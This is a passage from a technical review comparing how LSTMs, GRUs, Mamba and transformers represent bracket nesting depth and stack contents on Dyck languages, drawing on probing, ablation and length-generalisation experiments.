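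One of those units, 1150, was active from the subject to the verb. It had unusually strong connections to the number units' gates, which pushed the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. This is good evidence that the LSTM uses structural information to protect its memory. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM has a counter unit, since unit 1150 marks whether one particular dependency is open, not how many are open.

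These sentences do not require a stack either, because "car" has no verb of its own. *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) used a task that does require one. Each noun in a nested sentence needs a verb that agrees with it, and the verbs come in the reverse order of the nouns. With singular and plural as the two bracket types, this has the same structure as Dyck-2. Removing unit 23 alone lowered the network's performance at several depths when the noun was singular. With three levels of nesting, this unit's activity encoded all three nouns. That is closer to a short stack written in the digits of a number than to a separate slot for each noun, although the network's overall activity followed a similar pattern.

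For counting, the best evidence comes from Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to read between 1 and 20 tokens followed by a signal, then produce the same number of response tokens. The task resembles reading a run of open brackets and producing the right number of close brackets. They then transferred the count from one run to another. If a network has counted to 7 and receives a count of 3 from another run just before the signal, it should produce three tokens if it uses that count.

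Grant and colleagues first tried this with individual units. In an LSTM with 20 units, the values of two units closely followed the count. But swapping both values between runs produced the right number of tokens in only 39.9% of trials, and the mistakes showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. They then trained a linear map to find the combination of all 20 units that best carried the count. Swapping the value of that combination worked in 82.6% of trials.

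The LSTM therefore used the count, but stored it across more units than the plots suggested. The same may be true of the larger LSTMs whose cell values Suzgun and colleagues plotted, though not of their one-unit network.

A successful transfer does not always show which method the network uses. In one version of the task, the same kind of linear map worked in over 95% of trials for GRUs whether Grant and colleagues assumed a single count that rises and then falls or two separate counts that both rise. The single count equals the difference between the two separate counts, so a sufficiently flexible map can find either.

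They also tested two-layer transformers without position codes, replacing the entire first-layer vector at the latest position with one from another run. The replacement did not carry over to later positions, because the transformers recomputed the count from the visible tokens at each step. A recurrent network would have continued from the new count. An averaging transformer should behave this way when one of its depth values is wrong.

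Jiang supplies the only direct comparison of this kind on bracket strings that includes recurrent networks. To get around the problem of leftover copies, the study removes one probe direction, trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats the process. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that four-layer networks lost on Dyck-2 when they lost 32 of their 128 dimensions in this way, with random directions for comparison:

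| Network | Depth directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% |

All five networks depended on the directions that encode depth. The evidence is weakest for the LSTM, where removing random directions also did considerable damage and the results varied a lot between runs. The ablations also left some depth information in place. Even after the removal of 100 of the 128 dimensions, a new probe still predicted depth with 31% to 45% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

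The experiment tells us only a limited amount about predicting brackets, because the networks' task was to name the depth, so they were bound to need it. A network trained to predict close brackets might encode different things, and Jiang found signs of this. In the third layer of transformers trained to name the stack top, a probe could identify the stack top 96% of the time on a set where guessing gives 50%. In transformers trained to name the depth, the probe was right only 54% of the time. This difference disappeared in much larger pretrained models when the networks compared were equally accurate, so it may not be general.

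The ablation changed the vectors that each layer passes up to the next, but not the state that an LSTM or GRU layer carries from one token to the next, so any counter inside the layer kept running. The result therefore shows that later layers use depth from earlier ones, but not which units do the counting.

The evidence is more direct for transformers than for recurrent networks. Researchers have intervened on transformers that predict close brackets, but the nearest experiments on recurrent networks involve English agreement, counting up once and then down once, or naming the depth. No published study appears to have switched off a counter unit or overwritten a stack slot in an LSTM trained to predict the brackets of Dyck-k.

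A recurrent network that reliably closes distant brackets must be using its state to do so, since it has no other access to them. The missing experiments are therefore needed mainly to determine whether it keeps those brackets in separate slots.

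## How LSTMs and transformers differ when trained on the same brackets

If LSTMs and transformers tracked nesting by the same mechanism, they should need similar amounts of memory and make errors on similar strings. Researchers can test both predictions by training both networks on the same brackets and comparing their scores. Two early studies did this with a depth limit of 10 and ranked the networks in opposite orders.

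In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020), Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal found that LSTMs stayed accurate on strings three times as long as those in training, while transformers did not. Yao and colleagues (2021) found that a transformer could do well on longer strings with smaller vectors than an LSTM needed.

| | Experiment of 2020 | Experiment of 2021 |
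|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(2,10) | Dyck-(8,10) |
| Training data | 10,000 strings of up to 50 tokens | 2 million tokens, in strings of up to 700 |
| Test strings | 102 to 150 tokens | 701 to 1,400 tokens |
| Measure | strings with every prediction correct | close-bracket accuracy |
| Sizes tried | 4 to 256 | 10 to 100 |
| LSTM | 96.0% | passes 95% with 50 units |
| Transformer | 36.3% | passes 95% with 30 numbers per layer |

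### Why the rankings differ

Whole-string accuracy and close-bracket accuracy are on very different scales. In the 2020 experiment, one wrong prediction failed a string of about 126 tokens. If errors were independent, a transformer that got 36.3% of such strings right would get 99.2% of its single predictions right. A network with 95% close-bracket accuracy would almost never get through a string of 1,000 tokens without a mistake, because it would have to close about 500 brackets correctly. So the transformers of 2020 had learned more than you would guess from their score. But the choice of measure can't explain the ranking in either study, since each study used the same measure for both networks.

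The position codes explain more. Yao and colleagues tried three kinds, and the two standard ones (learned codes, and sines and cosines) failed on longer strings. Learned codes fail because training never adjusts the vectors for positions 701 to 1,400. Sines and cosines are defined at every position, but the network was not trained on the later ones.

The third code, the position divided by 6,000, did work. It reached 0.12 in training and 0.23 in testing, so the longer test strings took it only somewhat beyond the range seen in training. But Yao and colleagues also gave this code its own entry in each vector, whereas the standard codes were added to the token's own vector, so the separation may have mattered as much as using a number that rises with position. The new code did worse than learned codes in a language model trained to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text, with a validation loss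 of 1.55 against 1.31.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also suggest that their transformers failed because the position codes were unfamiliar. That doesn't explain the failure of the transformers they tested without position codes, which may have had too few layers. Hayakawa and Sato's constructions without position codes use at least three layers, while Bhattamishra and colleagues' search over settings included no more than two.

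If Yao and colleagues had tried only the standard codes, they would probably have ranked the LSTM first on long strings too. The experiments also differ in how much spare memory the LSTMs had. The size formula of Hewitt and colleagues gives 20 units for Dyck-(2,10), and the 2020 search went up to 256. For Dyck-(8,10), the formula gives 80 units, and Yao and colleagues tested sizes well below that. The 2020 experiment therefore mainly tests how networks extrapolate when they have ample memory, while the later one mainly tests how little memory they can work with.

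### How much of the stack the LSTM remembers

The LSTM that passed 95% in 2021 had 50 units, 30 fewer than the hand-built stack, so it had probably not learned that construction. It could still have stored complete stacks another way, because 31 bits are enough to give every possible stack its own code, and 50 units can hold that many even at one bit each.

The LSTM could also have stored less than a complete stack, because 95% accuracy on close brackets does not require one. The strings came from a random process in which opening and closing are equally likely unless the stack is empty or full, so each of the ten levels of nesting accounts for a tenth of all close brackets. Half of the outermost brackets close immediately. Only 5% of close brackets therefore match an outermost bracket that has others nested inside it. An LSTM that forgot the outermost bracket as soon as another one opened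 would still score about 95%.

This calculation depends on how Yao and colleagues averaged their results. Hewitt and colleagues gave every distance between partners the same weight. Yao and colleagues weighted each distance by how often it occurs, because the rate for a very long distance may come from a single example. They report similar findings with both methods, which makes such a crude failure less likely. The measure still doesn't test whether a network can detect when the stack is full or when the string may end.

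Yao and colleagues then trained both networks on sixteen languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits of 3 to 15. They tried sizes of 10, 30 and 50 and kept the best result. The transformer scored above 99.9% at the trained lengths and above 94% on longer strings in every language. The LSTM fell below 80% on three of them, at the trained lengths as well as on longer strings:

| Language | Units in the hand-built LSTM | Bits needed for a full stack |
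|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(128,10) | 200 | 70 |
| Dyck-(32,15) | 210 | 75 |
| Dyck-(128,15) | 300 | 105 |

These are the three languages with the largest stacks. The next largest, Dyck-(32,10), needs 140 units in the hand-built network and 50 bits for a full stack. The LSTMs did badly exactly where a full stack needs more than 50 bits and the network had at most 50 units. This could be a coincidence, since each unit can hold more than one bit, but it is what we would expect if trained LSTMs store about one bit per unit. Length cannot be the cause, because the LSTMs failed even at the lengths they were trained on.

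A shortage of training data may have contributed. Two million tokens is a tenth of the largest training set that Hewitt and colleagues used, and with 128 bracket types, most possible stacks never appear in the training data. But the transformer learned from the same data. A depth lookup searches by depth and copies the bracket's type, so the network doesn't have to be trained on each stack separately.

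The need for more units may also be specific to LSTMs rather than shared by all recurrent networks. Sarrof and colleagues' two-layer Mamba models were almost perfect on Dyck-(8,10) with a width of only 20, on strings of the same lengths. Yao and colleagues saw no improvement with two-layer LSTMs. But the widths of the two designs aren't directly comparable, because Mamba's state contains several numbers for each unit of width.

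### Longer strings and deeper strings

A string can be longer than those in training without nesting any deeper, and it can be deeper without being longer. The mechanisms in this field predict different trouble in the two cases:

| Mechanism | Longer strings, same depth | Deeper strings, same length |
|---|---|---|
| Counter unit | small errors add up slowly | errors grow with the square of the depth |
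| Stack slots | a bracket that stays open for long may fade | the slots run out |
| Depth as an average | neighbouring depths become harder to tell apart | the network needs directions for depths it has not seen |
| Depth lookup | more brackets compete for attention | the lookup depends on those new directions |

With a forget gate of 0.99, a stored bracket keeps 67% of its value after 40 tokens but less than 1% after 500. Training only on strings of 40 tokens does little to push the gate closer to 1.

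For an averaging transformer, a difference of one in depth changes the average by 0.02 at position 50 and by 0.0007 at position 1,400. Rounding eventually erases this difference. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) repeats an earlier observation that at fixed precision every attention weight rounds to zero beyond some length, and it leaves the sums inside attention unrounded to avoid this. With 16-bit numbers, though, uniform attention weights round to zero only after tens of millions of tokens, so the failures at 150 or 1,400 tokens must come from what the networks have learned.

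Soft attention also spreads out as strings get longer. Suppose the correct bracket scores 6 points higher than every other token. With 40 competitors it receives 91% of the attention, but with 2,560 it receives only 14%. A network can prevent this by learning a larger gap, but short training strings do not require one.

The 2020 experiments help to separate length from depth, because Bhattamishra and colleagues trained and tested networks both with and without the depth limit. All of them trained on strings of up to 50 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings without a mistake, averaged over the five best settings for each network:

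| Language | Network | 52–100 tokens, any depth | 52–100 tokens, depth up to 10 | 102–150 tokens, depth up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 21.8 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Dyck-3 | LSTM | 54.0 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-3 | Transformer | 26.2 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| Dyck-4 | LSTM | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| Dyck-4 | Transformer | 36.6 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

LSTMs struggled with longer strings mostly because those strings were more deeply nested. On strings of 52 to 100 tokens, the depth limit raised their score on Dyck-2 from 75.1% to 99.6% and nearly doubled their score on Dyck-4.

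The transformers' results are less uniform. On Dyck-2, the limit raised their score at 52 to 100 tokens from 21.8% to 92.1%, although positions beyond 50 were new to them in both tests. Unfamiliar position codes therefore cannot fully explain the lower score. On Dyck-4, the limit helped much less, and the codes may have been the larger problem.

Even with a depth limit, longer strings tend to be deeper. If all correct strings were equally likely, a string of 50 brackets would reach a depth of about 7 on average, and a string of 126 would reach about 13. With a limit of 10, many of the longest test strings must therefore come close to it, but relatively few training strings do. So the last column doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

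Bhattamishra and colleagues also varied depth while keeping the range of lengths the same. They trained networks on strings of up to 100 tokens and depth 15, then tested them on depths 16 to 20. Both architectures got gradually worse as depth increased, but the transformers did better than the LSTMs, which had done better on longer strings. This is good evidence that the two fail on different strings. The depth result also fits the mechanisms, since an LSTM has to store another bracket for each extra level, whereas a transformer's depth lookup only has to distinguish one more depth.

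The gradual decline is harder to reconcile with neat stack slots. Hewitt and colleagues hand-built an LSTM for a depth of 3. At a fourth open bracket, it has no free slot and its output gates hide all three stored brackets, so it responds as if the stack were empty. The next close bracket makes all three visible at once, and the one after that erases them all. An LSTM like this would collapse at the first level beyond its capacity. But an average over several networks with different capacities would fall more smoothly, so the curves don't rule out slots.

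On strings of the lengths used in training, the LSTMs did well even without a depth limit, scoring 99.5% on Dyck-2. Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs had failed on this language in 2019. Bhattamishra and colleagues think their more thorough search for good settings may explain the difference, and report that eight units could be enough. When they used one of their LSTMs as a generator, it produced all 1,619 correct Dyck-2 strings of up to ten brackets, including the empty string, and nothing else.

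Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested what the LSTMs stored internally. A small probe with one hidden layer recovered the depth from the cell state at every step of every test string. In a second experiment, ten linear readouts identified the bracket at each level of the stack, including on strings up to three times the training length. The readouts were trained together with the LSTM, so training also pushed the network to make the stack readable. This shows that an LSTM can keep a complete stack in a simple form on long strings, but one trained only to predict brackets might not do so. They didn't run either test on the transformers.

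### Transformers and length in 2026

More recent experiments confirm that transformers can learn bounded nesting easily and still fail to extend it to longer strings. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, transformers of every size solved bounded Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 when the test strings were the same length as the training strings. In a separate test, the researchers trained other transformers on strings of length 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. They combined three network sizes with nine ways of handling position, including no position encoding, and trained each combination from five random starts. With the depth limit, none of the 27 combinations got 90% of strings fully right at every length.

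All the theories in the comparison that apply to these languages predict that bounded nesting is easy for transformers. The networks' success at fixed lengths supports that prediction, so the problem is which solution training finds.

These results conflict less with those of 2021 than they seem to. Yao and colleagues tested strings only twice as long as the training strings, not eight times as long, and a network with 95% close-bracket accuracy would fail the 2026 standard at any string length. They also trained their transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, where a method that works only for early positions is of little use.

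Surprisingly, one transformer with a start token and no position code did generalise to length 256 on Dyck-1 without a depth limit, though it was the only one of five random starts to succeed. This may be because counting without a depth limit requires only the sign of the average, at any length. With a limit of 4, the network must also recognise when no further bracket may open, by distinguishing an average of 4/i from 3/i at position i, a gap that shrinks as the string grows.

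Recurrent networks have shown the reverse pattern. Sarrof and colleagues' 2024 Mamba models generalized well to longer Dyck-1 strings only when depth was limited, which keeps the recurrent state's values within a fixed range. When a transformer's attention averages over the string, the exact depth becomes harder to recover as the string grows, but its sign does not. This difference follows from how the two mechanisms store depth, so it is better evidence than an overall score that depends on the choice of positional encoding.

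### A bracket that stays open

In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, a transformer and Mamba2, a newer version of Mamba, on the same 10,000 strings of 10 to 40 tokens from Dyck-(30,5). After each token, the network had to output the close bracket that matches the top of the stack, or a star if no bracket was open.

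The hardest test opens one or more brackets and then repeats a single pair indefinitely, as in `[()()()()`. After each `(`, the correct closing bracket is `)`, which the network can determine from the last token alone. After each `)`, it is `]`, which depends on a `[` that gets further away with every repetition. A network that has lost the `[` still gets half of the answers right, so a score of 50% means it has retained nothing useful. Repetition lengthens the string without increasing its maximum depth, so this test isolates the effect of length much better than random strings do.

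The LSTM, the transformer and Mamba2 all became less accurate soon after the strings became longer than those used in training. Pretraining on ordinary text delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter transformer, on the same short strings, and its accuracy was near 50% at a length of 20,480.

Here the two architectures fail on the same strings, but possibly for different reasons. In the LSTM, the stored `[` may fade because the forget gates are not close enough to 1. The transformer can still attend to the `[`, but thousands of other tokens compete for that attention, and the network may never have used the bracket's position code. Failing on the same strings is therefore weak evidence that the two share a mechanism, especially when the test is hard enough to defeat both.

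Takashiro and colleagues built a recurrent network that does much better. Like an LSTM, it carries its state from token to token, but it updates the state five times for each token. Every update uses attention and the same weights. Its accuracy stayed at about 80% up to a length of 100,000. If it got all the easy answers right, it must have identified the distant bracket correctly about 60% of the time.

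Unlike an ordinary transformer, this network uses attention to update a recurrent memory. One part of the network attends to its own last four outputs, but no part can attend to the original `[` thousands of tokens earlier, so any information about that bracket has to be in the state the network carries forward.

To test which component mattered, Takashiro and colleagues kept the repeated updates but replaced the attention-based core with other networks. An ordinary transformer block also generalised well inside the loop, although a transformer on its own had failed. An LSTM core with an added feed-forward network was competitive too. Carrying a state forward and refining it repeatedly seems to matter more for this task than the choice between attention and gates.

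The comparison has some limits. The repeated updates take extra computation, and in a timing test on another task the network took about three times as long as Mamba and the transformer. It was smaller, however, with 1.4 million parameters against 37 million for the LSTM and 21 million for the transformer. The researchers also chose each network's learning rate by its accuracy on random strings of 1,280 to 2,560 tokens. All the networks had this advantage, but the tuning, unlike the training, used long strings.

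Takashiro and colleagues then applied the same linear probe to the different networks, which few other studies have done. They trained the probe to identify the type of every unclosed bracket from the network's state at a single position. The training strings had 10 to 40 tokens, and the test strings had 2,560. In their own network, the probe could still read all five levels of the stack. The other networks mostly retained only the top bracket, or lost brackets as more time passed since they opened.

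This probe comes close to testing whether the brackets below the top can be read at a single position, as they must be in a recurrent network but would not be with a depth lookup. But Takashiro and colleagues discuss the other networks as a group, without assigning one pattern to the transformer and the other to the LSTM. They also ran the probe at lengths where those networks were already giving wrong answers. If the lower brackets can't be read in a failing transformer, the cause could be a lookup that never needed them or the failure itself. The probe would be more informative at lengths where both networks still predict correctly.

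A second version of the probe tested networks trained on strings no deeper than 5 with strings that reached depth 10 without being longer. Takashiro and colleagues retrained only the probe, not the networks, to cover the extra levels. Their own network again retained more of the stack than the others. Five fixed slots could not hold a sixth bracket, so the network's memory must either be organised more flexibly or have spare capacity after training.
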